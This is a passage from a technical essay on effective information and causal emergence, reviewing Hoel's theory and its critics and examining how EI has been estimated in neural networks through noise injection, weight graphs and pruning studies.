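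Dewhurst still considers the theory useful. He links it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "real patterns", which are regularities that support predictions and describe a system more efficiently than a complete list of its details. Whether a pattern meets that standard is objective, and EI offers a way to look for such patterns. Someone who thinks causation is nothing more than these informational relationships could even call the result ontological, though only in a weak sense. The reweighting argument fits his reading well, since the four-state chain is the same in all four cells of the table.

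### Other measures and other interventions

If causal emergence were only an artefact of EI and its uniform weights, other measures of causation should not show it. Comolatti and Hoel tested this with a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. Their main model has 16 states in two groups of eight. Every state always leads to a state in the other group, so at the coarse level the system alternates between the groups. At the detailed level, they varied how predictable each transition was and to what extent different states led to the same next state.

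They also varied the interventions, using three distributions:

- the observational distribution, which weights each state by how often the system visits it in the long run
- the maximum-entropy distribution, which weights all states equally
- a local distribution, which covers only states close to the current one, for example those that differ from 001 in at most one digit (001, 101, 011 and 000, at 1/4 each)

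Every measure except one showed causal emergence in some conditions, most strongly where the detailed transitions were noisy and overlapped. The exception was EI under the observational distribution, which is ordinary mutual information. Individual transitions still showed gains under that distribution, but the average over all transitions did not. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, credits Aaronson with raising this point and concludes that EI is a conservative measure of emergence.

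The twelve measures are not independent, so their agreement is less impressive than the count suggests. Several are the same formula under different names, and under certain assumptions, three that Pearl derived match earlier ones by other authors. One measure showed emergence in every condition Comolatti and Hoel tried, but they doubt that it measures causation properly. It counts how many digits of the next state change when someone flips one digit of the current state.

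Much of the gain in their model arises because it is much easier to bring about some state in a group than one particular member of it. In the noisiest version, each state leads to each of the eight states in the other group with probability 1/8. The philosopher Ellery Eells measured causal strength as the probability of the effect given the cause, minus its probability given the alternatives. For a single transition between microstates, with equal weights on the 15 alternatives, this is 1/8 − 7/120 = 1/15, or about 0.07. For the transition from one group to the other, it is 1 − 0 = 1. Reweighting plays no part in this increase, because the groups are the same size and equal weights on the 16 states already give each group half. EI with uniform weights is 1 bit at both levels.

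The reweighting argument therefore does not account for emergence in measures like this one, but it still applies to the gain in EI. Comolatti and Hoel answer Aaronson by noting that mutual information over observed states is not generally considered a causal measure. His objection does not depend on observation, though. In the four-state chain, the experimenter sets every state from outside, and the gain still disappears when both descriptions share the same weights.

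Comolatti and Hoel themselves have doubts about uniform weights. Suppose a friend promises to water your plant but forgets, and the plant dies. It would have survived if either the friend or the Queen of England had watered it. Giving every conceivable intervention equal weight makes the Queen as much a cause of the plant's death as the friend. Comolatti and Hoel consider uniform weights acceptable when the model has already been restricted to relevant possibilities, as with a set of connected logic gates. In general they favour local interventions as a compromise, though they admit that this doesn't settle how local the interventions must be.

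### Causal Emergence 2.0

In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel responds to the criticism by scoring descriptions on effectiveness alone. He acknowledges in his newsletter announcement, *Now published*, that EI was a particular reason the original theory did not convince everyone.

The new theory also measures the effectiveness added by each step in a path of successive mergers, instead of selecting a single best scale. For the four-state chain, effectiveness is 0.41 with all four states, 0.58 after merging states 1 and 2, and 1 after merging state 3 with them. The two mergers contribute 0.17 and 0.42, for a total causal emergence of 0.59. Hoel calls the entropy of these contributions the system's emergent complexity, which is higher when the gains are spread over many scales. This answers a further complaint by Eberhardt and Lee, that the original theory had no place for the many intermediate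 levels at which scientists describe causes.

Hoel still recommends equal weights at each scale, but says detecting emergence no longer depends on them. As evidence, he takes the earlier system with two blocks of four states and gradually shifts the probabilities until every state leads only to itself. The weights on the blocks follow from those on the states, as Aaronson demanded. The table gives the values calculated with uniform weights at the start, halfway and at the end.

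| | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| EI, eight states | 1 bit | 1.45 bits | 3 bits |
| EI, two blocks | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Effectiveness, eight states | 0.33 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Effectiveness, two blocks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain in EI from merging | 0 bits | −0.45 bits | −2 bits |
| Gain in effectiveness from merging | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0 |

The gain in effectiveness remains without any reweighting. At the start, both descriptions carry 1 bit, and their effectiveness differs only because that bit is divided by log₂ 8 = 3 for the eight states and by log₂ 2 = 1 for the two blocks. Halfway through, the eight states carry more information about the future than the two blocks do, but this still counts as emergence under the theory. Hoel would say that effectiveness is the right measure because it ignores size and tracks how reliable and specific the causal relationships are. A critic could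 answer that the normalisation issue now lies in the divisor instead of the weights.

Both factors contribute to the gain in the four-state chain. Changing the weights to 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 raises the effectiveness of the full description from 0.41 to 0.50, and dividing by log₂ 2 instead of log₂ 4 then raises it to 1. Reweighting therefore still contributes to the reported gain whenever the theory uses equal weights at each scale and the groups differ in size, but it no longer accounts for all of it.

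The objection about ambiguous macrostates is now much weaker, because Hoel checks each grouping by starting the system in every possible state and following it for five steps at both scales. He discards any grouping whose predictions differ at all from those of the full system. The states in a surviving group may lead to different microstates, but they must lead to the same groups. A grouping like total cholesterol, whose members have opposite effects on the outcome of interest, would fail the check. This protection depends on a strict check, and Hoel mentions that relaxing it might reveal more emergence in large systems.

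The revision also makes the choice of grouping less dependent on the rate of measurement, at least in the deterministic chain above. Effectiveness is highest for the same two groups, states 1 to 3 and state 4, whether the observer looks at every step or every other step. The gain still depends on the rate, and is 0.25 for single steps and 0.59 for double steps.

Dewhurst's conclusion stands. Hoel agrees that macroscales can be fully reducible to their microscales, and maintains only that their gains in determinism and specificity are not fully reducible. Those gains come from reducing uncertainty, and Hoel considers it still a matter of speculation whether the uncertainty in scientific models lies in the world or only in human knowledge.

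### What this leaves for an approximation

EI keeps a smaller role in the new theory. Multiplying effectiveness by log₂ n recovers EI, and Hoel suggests doing so when a researcher wants a single scale that keeps as much detail as possible. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* still uses the original form of EI to build causal graphs.

Most of the dispute is about comparing scales, which is not necessary when estimating the EI of one layer of a neural network. But the reweighting argument also affects EI at a single scale, because the effect of weighting states equally depends on how they are divided. In the four-state chain, for example, splitting the merged state back into its three original states lowers EI from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, even though the three behave identically.

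With continuous variables, the choice of scale has the same effect. Suppose a unit switches on when its input exceeds 0.1, and the experimenter sets inputs between 0.01 and 1. If the inputs are uniform over that range, the unit is on 91% of the time and EI is 0.44 bits. If they are uniform in the logarithm of the input, as with sound levels spaced evenly in decibels, the unit is on half the time and EI is 1 bit. "Uniform" therefore specifies a single distribution of interventions only after a scale for the input has been chosen.

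Effectiveness is no easier to carry over to real-valued activations, because it depends on the number of states. In the earlier example of y = 2x, with x between 0 and 1 and y readable in steps of 0.01, EI was about 7.6 bits. Dividing the range of x into 1,000 cells gives an effectiveness of 0.77, and a million cells give 0.38, though the function and the precision of the reading are the same. EI approaches a finite value as the cells get smaller, so it remains the more practical target, provided that the interventions used to estimate it are specified.

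Local interventions are another possible target. Comolatti and Hoel found that most measures behaved much the same under local interventions as under the other two distributions. They suggest that small perturbations could replace exhaustive search when the causes that matter lie close together. In a transformer, staying close to the current state would also avoid activations that no real input produces. But the result would describe the network only near that state, so a different input could give a different value.

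## Injecting noise into small trained networks

If an experimenter cannot list every state of a layer, they can set the layer to a random sample of states. In *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) took small trained networks, overwrote one layer's activations with random values, recorded the next layer's activations, and estimated EI by counting.

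Marrow and colleagues wanted to understand why networks often perform well on inputs they did not see in training. Other researchers had studied this by measuring the mutual information between a network's layers and a particular data set, but that figure changes with the data set. Marrow and colleagues argued that performance on unseen inputs must depend on the network's causal structure, which stays the same whatever data it receives.

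### How the measurement works

Take a layer of n units that feeds a layer of m units. The nonlinear function that each unit applies to its weighted sum is its activation function. A common one is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the range of each unit into B bins of equal width.
2. Draw a random value for each of the n input units, independently and uniformly over the range.
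3. Compute the m outputs.
4. Replace every value with the number of its bin. The inputs now form one of Bⁿ joint states and the outputs one of Bᵐ.
5. Repeat this N times, counting how often each input state, each output state and each pair of the two occurs.
6. Turn the counts into frequencies and compute EI = H(inputs) + H(outputs) − H(inputs and outputs together).

All the input units change at once, so the result includes synergistic effects, such as the joint effect of two inputs on a unit that switches on when exactly one of them is on. Marrow and colleagues injected the noise separately at each layer. Later work saved computation by injecting it only at the network's input.

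### A single connection

The simplest case is one sigmoid unit with one input between 0 and 1. The table gives the EI for three weights, calculated directly with 8 bins, so the maximum is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

| Weight | Range of outputs | EI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 to 0.73 | 0.95 bits |
| e ≈ 2.72 | 0.50 to 0.94 | 1.64 bits |
| 20 | 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.36 bits |

With a weight of 1, the outputs fall into only two of the eight bins. With a weight of 20, they cover the upper half of the range, but about 90% of inputs produce an output in the top bin. The unit is saturated, so changing its input rarely moves the output to a different bin. EI is highest at intermediate weights.

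Marrow and colleagues reported that effective information peaks at a weight of e (≈ 2.718) for the sigmoid and at coth(1) ≈ 1.31 for tanh, a similar S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. They concluded that the most important weights in a network may not be the largest. They did not derive these values, and the match with e seems approximate, since a direct calculation with very narrow bins puts the sigmoid's peak at about 2.70.

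Their third activation function was ReLU, which outputs 0 for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged. They reported a peak in EI at a weight of 1 and attributed the decline beyond it to saturation, as with the other two functions. But ReLU does not saturate for positive sums. The peak probably comes from the chosen output range rather than from ReLU itself. The software that accompanies the study, deep-ei's *Source code for deep_ei*, counts ReLU outputs only between 0 and 10 and discards any sample with a higher output. If the inputs also run from 0 to 10, a weight of 2 puts half of the outputs above that range. With 64 bins, EI is then 6 bits at a weight of 1 and 5 bits at a weight of either 2 or 1/2.

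### Two small classifiers

Marrow and colleagues trained networks on two standard classification tasks. In Iris, the network classifies a flower as one of three species from four measurements. In MNIST, it identifies a handwritten digit from an image of 28 by 28 pixels. To make EI feasible to compute, they shrank the MNIST images to 5 by 5 pixels and kept only the digits 0 to 4.

| | Iris | Reduced MNIST |
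|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 4-5-5-3 | 25-6-6-5 |
| Passes through the training data | 4,000 | 500 |
| Training runs | 3 | 3 |
| Noise samples per EI estimate | 10⁷ | 10⁷ |

The article's plots for MNIST show four sets of connections rather than three, so the plotted network probably had another hidden layer of six units. With or without that layer, it had fewer than 300 weights.

In both tasks, EI changed most while the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, was falling fastest. Later, once the networks began to overfit, improving only on their training examples, EI stayed roughly flat. Networks with tanh and ReLU units behaved much the same.

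This pattern is weaker evidence than it may seem. Marrow and colleagues judged it by eye from three runs per task, and their training method, gradient descent, would tend to produce it anyway. Gradient descent moves the weights furthest when the loss is steepest, so almost any quantity that depends on the weights will change most then. The flat stretch during overfitting fits the same explanation.

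It is also uncertain what a change in binned EI means. The exact mutual information across a noiseless layer of continuous units is infinite before and after training, so only the binned estimate, which has limited resolution, changes. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) examined earlier experiments that used bins to track information during training on ordinary data, and concluded that they had actually measured clustering, the tendency of a layer's activations to gather in a few places. The same applies to injected noise. If training pushes a layer's outputs together until they share bins, the estimate falls, even if the exact outputs would still distinguish the inputs.

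### Sensitivity, degeneracy and joint effects

Marrow and colleagues also wanted to separate what each connection transmits by itself from what the connections do together. They defined two sums over all pairs of an input unit i and an output unit j:

sensitivity = Σ I(i; j), where only unit i receives noise and all other inputs are 0

EI_parts = Σ I(i; j), where all inputs receive noise at once

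From these they derived two differences:

degeneracy = sensitivity − EI

φ_feedforward = EI − EI_parts

They described degeneracy as the information a layer loses when its connections overlap. φ_feedforward measures joint effects and can be negative. They interpreted positive values as a sign of mostly informative joint effects and negative values as a sign of mostly noisy ones.

Units that are either on or off make it easy to check these interpretations. The values below come from direct calculation with uniform interventions.

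| Layer | EI | EI_parts | EI − EI_parts | Sensitivity | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, each copied to its own output | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| On if exactly one of two inputs is on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| On if both inputs are on (AND) | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | −0.81 |
| On if at least one input is on (OR) | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 2 | 1.19 |
| One input copied to two outputs | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

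In the last row, φ_feedforward is −1 although the layer has no noise. The two outputs carry the same bit, and EI_parts counts it twice. A negative value can therefore mean redundancy. Degeneracy is 1 bit for the same reason, although the input can be recovered from either output. In Hoel's theory of Markov chains, by contrast, degeneracy means that the cause cannot be recovered from the effect.

AND and OR differ only in which state is called "on", so they have the same EI. But AND has a sensitivity of 0 bits and OR has 2 bits, because when the other input is held at 0, an AND gate always outputs 0, while an OR gate's output still follows the remaining input. AND's degeneracy is negative. The split between sensitivity and degeneracy therefore depends on the value the experimenter chooses for the other inputs.

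Wide layers are also likely to look degenerate simply because they have many connections. A layer with 25 inputs and 6 outputs has 150 input-output pairs, so with 8 bins its sensitivity could in principle reach 150 × 3 = 450 bits. Its EI cannot exceed the entropy of its six outputs, which is at most 6 × 3 = 18 bits.

Marrow and colleagues plotted sensitivity against degeneracy during training and called the plot the causal plane. EI is zero where the two are equal. The layers of the MNIST networks moved further across the plane and ended up further apart than those of the Iris networks. Sensitivity often rose first and degeneracy later. Giving an MNIST network five hidden layers did not make it more accurate, and its layers barely moved, which the researchers took as a sign that the extra layers were redundant.

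φ_feedforward also grew larger in the MNIST networks than in the Iris networks. The researchers suggested that recognising digits requires more joint effects, whereas simple boundaries mostly separate the three species. But the MNIST networks also had wider layers, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the task from that of size.

The researchers hypothesised that differences between layers help a network to generalise. An obvious test is to train one network on correct labels and another on random labels, which it can only memorise, and compare their paths across the plane. The software's page on PyPI, a repository of Python programs, lists this comparison among the experiments they had not yet tried, along with harder tasks for which a network needs several layers.

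### Why counting fails in wider layers

With 8 bins per unit, six units have 8⁶ = 262,144 joint states. Ten million samples put an average of 38 in each state, enough to estimate reasonably well what follows from it. The 25 input units of the MNIST network have 8²⁵ states, or about 4 × 10²². Averaging 38 samples per state there would take about 46 million years at a billion samples per second.

The estimate also cannot exceed log₂ N bits, where N is the number of samples. N samples can contain at most N different states, which limits any entropy computed from their frequencies, and therefore the mutual information. For 10⁷ samples the limit is about 23 bits. A layer that passes on all the information in seven units with 8 bins each has an EI of 21 bits, but with eight units it has 24, which is over the limit. Each further unit adds 3 bits and requires eight times as many samples. A layer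 of 1,000 units could have an EI as high as 3,000 bits.

The estimate can be wrong even below the ceiling. Among 10⁷ samples of the 25 MNIST inputs, the chance that any two share an input state is about one in a billion. If every input state occurs once, H(inputs) and H(inputs and outputs together) are both log₂ N, so they cancel in the formula and leave H(outputs). If the layer's six outputs were replaced with random numbers independent of the inputs, EI would be 0, but the estimate would be nearly 18 bits.

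For a real layer without noise, the result is less absurd, because the entropy of the binned outputs equals the mutual information between the exact inputs and the binned outputs. But the procedure defines EI with binned inputs too, which generally gives a lower value. Using fewer bins would not have solved the problem, since even two bins per unit give 33.6 million input states, more than the number of samples. The inflated EI would also raise φ_feedforward for that layer, because EI_parts does not have the same shortage of samples.

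Marrow and colleagues found that 10⁷ samples were enough for their networks to converge, but warned that wider layers might need many more. In their convergence plots for EI, which cover layers of two to six units, the estimate rises with the number of samples, then falls, and finally levels off. With few samples, nearly every input state is new, and the estimate is limited by log₂ N, which rises with the number of samples N. Once input states start to repeat, the counts include several output states for the same input state, and the estimate falls. In a layer with 25 inputs, this fall doesn't begin within 10⁷ samples, and the estimate can level off at the entropy of the outputs and look as if it has converged.

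### Extrapolating from fewer samples

EI_parts is much easier to estimate. It needs a separate table for each pair of units, with B² cells for B bins. With 8 bins, a layer with 30 inputs and 30 outputs needs 900 tables of 64 cells each, whereas a single table for the joint states would have 8⁶⁰ cells.

Even if two units are unrelated, a small sample will show some accidental association between them, so the estimate of EI_parts starts too high and falls as samples accumulate. A standard approximation for the excess is (B − 1)²/(2N ln 2) bits per pair when all the bins are in use. For the 30-by-30 layer and a million samples, the total excess is 0.03 bits with 8 bins and 42 bits with 256. This agrees with the researchers' remark that EI_parts can take millions of samples to converge with 256 bins.

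They handled this in two ways. Where they could afford it, they kept doubling the number of samples until they expected another doubling to change EI_parts by less than 5%. For larger layers, they computed it at 100,000, 200,000 and so on up to 2 million samples, and fitted the curve

EI_parts(s) = A/s^α + C

where s is the number of samples and A, α and C are constants chosen to match the results. As s grows, the first term vanishes and C remains. They read off the value of the curve at s = 10¹⁵ and reported that this was accurate in practice.

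The same curve doesn't work for EI because the EI estimate rises before it falls. The curve can only fall, since the software does not allow negative values of A. An experimenter whose samples all lie on the rising part can't tell from them where the peak is or how far the estimate will drop afterwards.

The two quantities also respond differently to the number of bins. Marrow and colleagues showed that EI_parts for a 30-by-30 layer settles at about the same value for any sufficiently large number of bins. They argued more generally that EI in a network converges, contrary to the claim that mutual information in a deterministic system is always infinite. But EI_parts stays finite because the other 29 random inputs act as noise on each input-output pair. Measuring a single connection or the EI of a whole layer includes all the inputs and leaves no such noise, so finer bins keep adding information,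 as with the map y = 2x. These results therefore depend on the number of bins, and two of them are comparable only if they use the same number.

### A limit on guaranteed estimates

A better estimator than counting might seem to be the solution. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that one kind of guarantee is out of reach for every estimator. Consider any method that takes N samples of two variables and returns a number, and suppose that for every possible distribution the number is at most the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. Then for N ≥ 50, whatever distribution the samples come from, the number is at most

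2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. For 10⁷ samples this is about 37 nats, or 54 bits. A guaranteed lower bound of 3,000 bits would take around 10⁴⁵⁰ samples.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, and repeats become likely once the number of draws is around the square root of the number of possibilities. N draws from a distribution with many more than N² states will therefore usually contain no repeats, so they look the same as draws from a distribution with infinitely many states. A cautious method has to allow for the smaller distribution, whose entropy is only a little over 2 ln N. The same limit applies to mutual information between discrete variables, which cannot exceed the entropy of either one. The result extends to continuous variables because their mutual information is the limit of the values obtained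 by dividing them into finer and finer bins.

The theorem applies only to guaranteed lower bounds that assume nothing about the distribution, so it does not rule out good estimates without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos proposed one that fits one model to X and another to X given Y, then subtracts the second estimated entropy from the first. They tested it on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, drawing 128 samples at each of 3,000 training steps. It estimated 104.2 nats, while a popular estimator that cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size returned 4.85, which is ln 128. However, the difference of entropies may be too high or too low, and the result does not show which.

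An experimenter who injects noise also knows far more than the theorem assumes, because they chose the distribution of the inputs and so know H(inputs) exactly. A second network could learn to guess the binned inputs from the outputs, and its average error on fresh samples would give an upper limit on H(inputs given outputs). Subtracting that limit from H(inputs) would give a lower bound on EI to which the theorem does not apply. The bound would be loose if the second network guessed poorly, and the experimenter would have to train a new one for every layer and every set of weights.

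Later methods also use the experimenter's knowledge of the function that the layer computes. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) replaced counting with a formula that treats the network's output as the centre of a Gaussian distribution and takes the slopes from the network's Jacobian. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) used the same approach and divided the result by the number of inputs, so that networks of different sizes could be compared. Neither formula needs a table of joint states, but both assume Gaussian noise and set its size from the network's prediction error, whereas counting real outputs requires no such assumption.

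## Estimates from the weights or from noise at the input

Counting joint states takes too many samples in wide layers, so researchers have tried two approaches that need less computation. One calculates EI from the connection weights alone, and the other injects noise only at the network's input instead of separately at each layer.

### A random walker on a graph

Klein and Hoel (2019), in *The emergence of informative higher scales in complex networks*, extended EI to graphs, which consist of nodes joined by weighted links. They imagine a walker that moves from node to node at random. Dividing the weights of a node's outgoing links by their total makes them sum to 1, so each can serve as the probability that the walker takes that link. If pᵢ is the list of probabilities for node i, and p̄ is the average of these lists over all nodes, then

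EI = H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ)

The average of H(pᵢ) is the uncertainty about a walker's next step. H(p̄) measures how widely walkers spread after one step if they start at every node equally often.

For a Markov chain, this formula gives the same result as the average divergence from the mean row. In Hoel's middle chain, the mean row has an entropy of 1.79 bits and the four rows have an average entropy of 0.79 bits, so EI is again 1 bit.

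As with the four-state chains, EI is 0 when every node links equally to all nodes. It reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when each of the N nodes leads to a single successor that no other node shares. In a large random graph where any two nodes are linked with probability p, EI approaches −log₂ p. For p = 0.01, this limit is about 6.6 bits, and adding more nodes doesn't increase it.

The method needs only a list of links, so Klein and Hoel could apply it to 84 real networks with up to 40,000 nodes. Technological networks such as power grids had the highest effectiveness on average, and biological networks the lowest.

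In the graph of a Markov chain, each node is a state of the system, so placing a walker on a node is the same as the intervention do(S = sᵢ). Klein and Hoel relax the requirement that nodes be states for other graphs. They caution that EI indicates causation only if the nodes and links represent dynamics, interactions or couplings. If the links represent only correlations, EI describes only the graph's structure.

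### Weights as probabilities

A neural network's weights represent real influences, but its nodes are units rather than states. A Markov chain is in one state at a time, whereas all the units in a layer are active at once, so placing a walker on one unit doesn't correspond to setting the layer's activations.

The difference is large in wide layers. If a layer copies 1,000 on-off units to 1,000 outputs, setting all the inputs at random gives an EI of 1,000 bits. The walker can start at only 1,000 places, so the graph formula gives log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. With one input and one output, the walker has only one place to go, so the graph formula gives 0 bits whatever the weight. Noise injection, however, gave 0.95 bits for a sigmoid unit with a weight of 1.

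Michaud's (2019) Python library torch-foresight applies the graph formula to neural networks. It runs a batch of the user's data through the network only to find the size of each layer, then calculates EI from the weights, ignoring biases and activation functions. A ReLU unit whose bias is so low that it never activates therefore counts the same as any other unit.

Weights can be negative, so the library has to convert them into probabilities. According to torch-foresight's *Source code for foresight.ei*, it replaces negative weights with 0 and divides each row by its sum by default. The user can instead choose a softmax, which replaces each weight w with eʷ before dividing by the sum, or apply a sigmoid to each weight before dividing.

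### What happens to minus signs

A layer that turns two inputs, a and b, into their sum and their difference has outgoing weights of (1, 1) for a and (1, −1) for b. The layer loses no information, because half the sum of the outputs is a and half their difference is b.

The simplest way to remove the minus sign would be to take absolute values. Both rows then become (1/2, 1/2). The average entropy and the entropy of the average are both 1 bit, so the graph formula gives an EI of 0, even though the outputs distinguish the two inputs perfectly.

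The library's default turns the rows into (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0) instead. Their average entropy is 0.5 bits and the entropy of their average, (3/4, 1/4), is 0.81 bits, so EI is 0.31 bits. The EI is no longer zero, but discarding negative weights causes other errors. The table compares the methods for four layers. Its second column gives the EI when an experimenter sets each input to 0 or 1 with equal probability and reads the outputs exactly.

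| Outputs | EI from interventions | Absolute values | Negatives set to 0 (default) | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.16 bits |
| −a and −b | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.16 bits |
| a + b and a − b | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.13 bits |
| a − b and b − a | 1.5 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |

Only the layer in the last row loses information, since both its outputs depend only on the difference between a and b. Yet it ties for the highest value under the default and has the single highest value under softmax. The default also gives 0 bits to a layer that just reverses the sign of its inputs.

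Dividing each row by its sum removes the size of the weights as well. Doubling every weight leaves EI unchanged, and an input with outgoing weights of 0.001 counts as much as one with weights of 10. Softmax does respond to size. If the weights in the first row of the table were 10 instead of 1, its softmax value would rise from 0.16 to nearly 1 bit. But e⁰ is 1, so softmax gives the walker a chance of crossing a connection with a weight of zero.

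The library combines all layers into one graph, which adds information about where the walker started. Suppose two successive layers each have two inputs and two outputs, and all their weights are 1. Each layer alone has an EI of 0 bits, but the combined graph has an EI of 1 bit, because the walker's next position shows which layer it came from. A deeper network can therefore have a higher EI even if its extra layers pass on nothing new.

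The library also uses the names "determinism" and "degeneracy" differently from Klein and Hoel, who define each by subtracting an entropy from log₂ N. The library uses the entropies themselves, so its "determinism" rises as the walker's steps become less predictable. torch-foresight's documentation page, *Effective Information*, gives EI as determinism minus degeneracy, which would be negative under the library's definitions. The code subtracts in the opposite order and returns the right sign.

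The same page shows EI during the training of a network without hidden layers. EI rises quickly while the loss is falling fastest, then declines and levels off, and finally rises slowly as the network overfits. In the noise-injection experiments, EI instead stayed roughly flat during overfitting. The networks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but graph EI responds to any change in the relative sizes of the weights, whether or not the layer transmits more information.

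Reading the weights takes little compute, since a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has only a million of them. However, the library handles only standard linear, convolutional and average-pooling layers, and its layer-by-layer calculation assumes that no connections skip a layer. Transformers have such connections. Their attention mechanism also makes the influence of one position in a text on another depend on the input, so a fixed table of weights can't describe that influence.

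### Injecting noise once

*On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning* (Ferianc, Sankaran and colleagues, 2021) kept the interventions but applied them only to the network's input. Structured pruning removes whole units from a network to save computation. Data-free methods choose those units without the original training data, which may be private.

Their method works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random inputs, with each input value following a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
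2. Run them through the network and record the activations at every layer.
3. Rescale the activations to lie between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 32 bins.
4. For each connection, estimate the mutual information between the units at its two ends.
5. Add up the results over each unit's incoming connections, and remove the units with the lowest totals, skipping connections from units already removed.

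Marrow and colleagues used uniform noise. Ferianc and colleagues preferred Gaussian noise because they considered it closer to real data, and it has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance.

Like EI_parts, a unit's total avoids counting joint states but treats the incoming connections as independent. A unit whose inputs matter only jointly can therefore score 0 and be among the first removed. The score also ignores outgoing connections, so a unit that no later unit uses can rank highly.

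### Noise that has passed through other layers

In the first layer, the noise is a maximum-entropy intervention for the chosen variance. In later layers, the activations follow from the noise and the earlier weights rather than being set directly, so they can be correlated, and some combinations may never occur.

Suppose the first layer copies an on-off input x to two units, u and v, which feed a third unit. The noise turns x on half the time, and u and v are always equal because both copy x. The table compares this with an experiment that sets u and v independently. "Score" is the sum of the mutual information over the two connections into the third unit.

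| Third unit | EI, u and v set independently | Score, u and v set independently | Joint information, noise at x | Score, noise at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies u | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| On if exactly one of u and v is on | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| On if both u and v are on | 0.81 bits | 0.62 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The unit in the first row has no connection from v, or one with a weight of zero, but with noise at x its mutual information with v is 1 bit, because x drives both. As in the swimwear problem, v predicts the unit without affecting it. Ferianc and colleagues argue that the noise must have caused any information found after injecting it. That is true of the noise at the input, but it doesn't show that one later unit affected another.

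The second row has the opposite error. Both u and v affect the third unit, but the noise never makes u and v differ, so the estimate misses their influence. In the third row, the joint information is higher than EI because the noise at x turns the third unit on half the time, while independent interventions turn it on a quarter of the time. Estimates from noise at the input can therefore be higher or lower than the EI of a later layer.

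The estimate for a later layer also depends on the layers before it, so retraining an early layer can change the estimate even if the later layer's weights stay the same. The later layer's EI under a fixed intervention distribution would not change.

The advantage of propagated noise is that it produces only activations the network can reach from some input. The network may not reach them in normal use, however, because independent Gaussian values for each pixel look like static, while neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar.

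### The pruning results

Ferianc and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). For each dataset they trained 12 fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers, using 64 to 256 units per layer for CIFAR-10 and 16 to 64 for SVHN. They compared the method with random removal and four other methods, including one based on the size of the weights. Later layers lost more units. At a maximum rate of 30%, for example, a network with two hidden layers lost 15% of the units in its first and 30% in its second.

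Error rates generally rose less with their method than with the others, particularly at low pruning rates, but the researchers called the improvements marginal. Errors increased with every method once the maximum pruning rate reached about 70%. Their method did worse in deeper networks, which they attributed to its treating connections as independent. It also underperformed on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They blamed the many black pixels in those images, which make the data very unlike Gaussian noise.

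The estimates of mutual information may be poor even in the first layer. A CIFAR-10 image supplies 3,072 inputs, from 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. If no small group of inputs dominates a unit, the average connection carries about 0.0002 bits. With 5,000 samples and all 32 bins in use, the standard approximation gives an accidental excess of 0.14 bits per connection. Many bins are likely to be nearly empty, which reduces the excess, but even a tenth of it would be about 60 times the real information. The excess is larger for units whose outputs spread over more bins, so the scores may partly rank units by that spread.

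Ferianc and colleagues also compared their ranking with one based on weight size and concluded that the two were only weakly related. But in the first layer of their largest CIFAR-10 network, the Spearman correlation was 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings. For the second layer, they report a Spearman correlation of 0.5 and a Kendall's τ, another measure of agreement, of −0.15. These two figures are incompatible if they describe the same pair of rankings without ties, because a τ of −0.15 limits the Spearman correlation to less than 0.3.

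Pruning is a weak test of an EI estimate because it uses only the order of the scores. An estimate ten times too high for every unit would lead to the same removals. A connection that carries more information is also not necessarily more important to the network's output. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021) compared the information flowing along individual connections with the effect of pruning them. The relationship was weaker on MNIST than on a smaller task, because removing any one connection from the larger network hardly changed its output.

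Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Unstructured Pruning in Linear Networks Using Effective Information*, returned to intervening within a single layer, which avoids propagated noise. They scored individual weights instead of whole units and reported removing more than 90% of the weights in linear layers with similar accuracy. They pruned iteratively, which normally means alternating removal with further training. That training can adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones, so the final accuracy doesn't measure how well the scores approximated EI.

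## Linear systems with Gaussian noise

For a linear layer with Gaussian noise, EI can be computed directly from the weights, without converting them into probabilities, as the graph formula requires, or counting samples. The single-pass estimate applies the linear-layer formula to a nonlinear network, with the network's Jacobian in place of the weights.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose a layer turns a list of n numbers, x, into a list of m numbers, y:

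y = Jx + ε

Here J is the matrix of weights and ε is noise. A linear function has the same slopes everywhere, so J is also the layer's Jacobian. An experimenter sets each input to an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σₓ². Each output receives its own Gaussian noise with variance σ_ε². The noise scale is α = σₓ²/σ_ε².

The mutual information between x and y is the entropy of y minus the entropy that remains for someone who knows x. For m Gaussian numbers, the continuous version of entropy is

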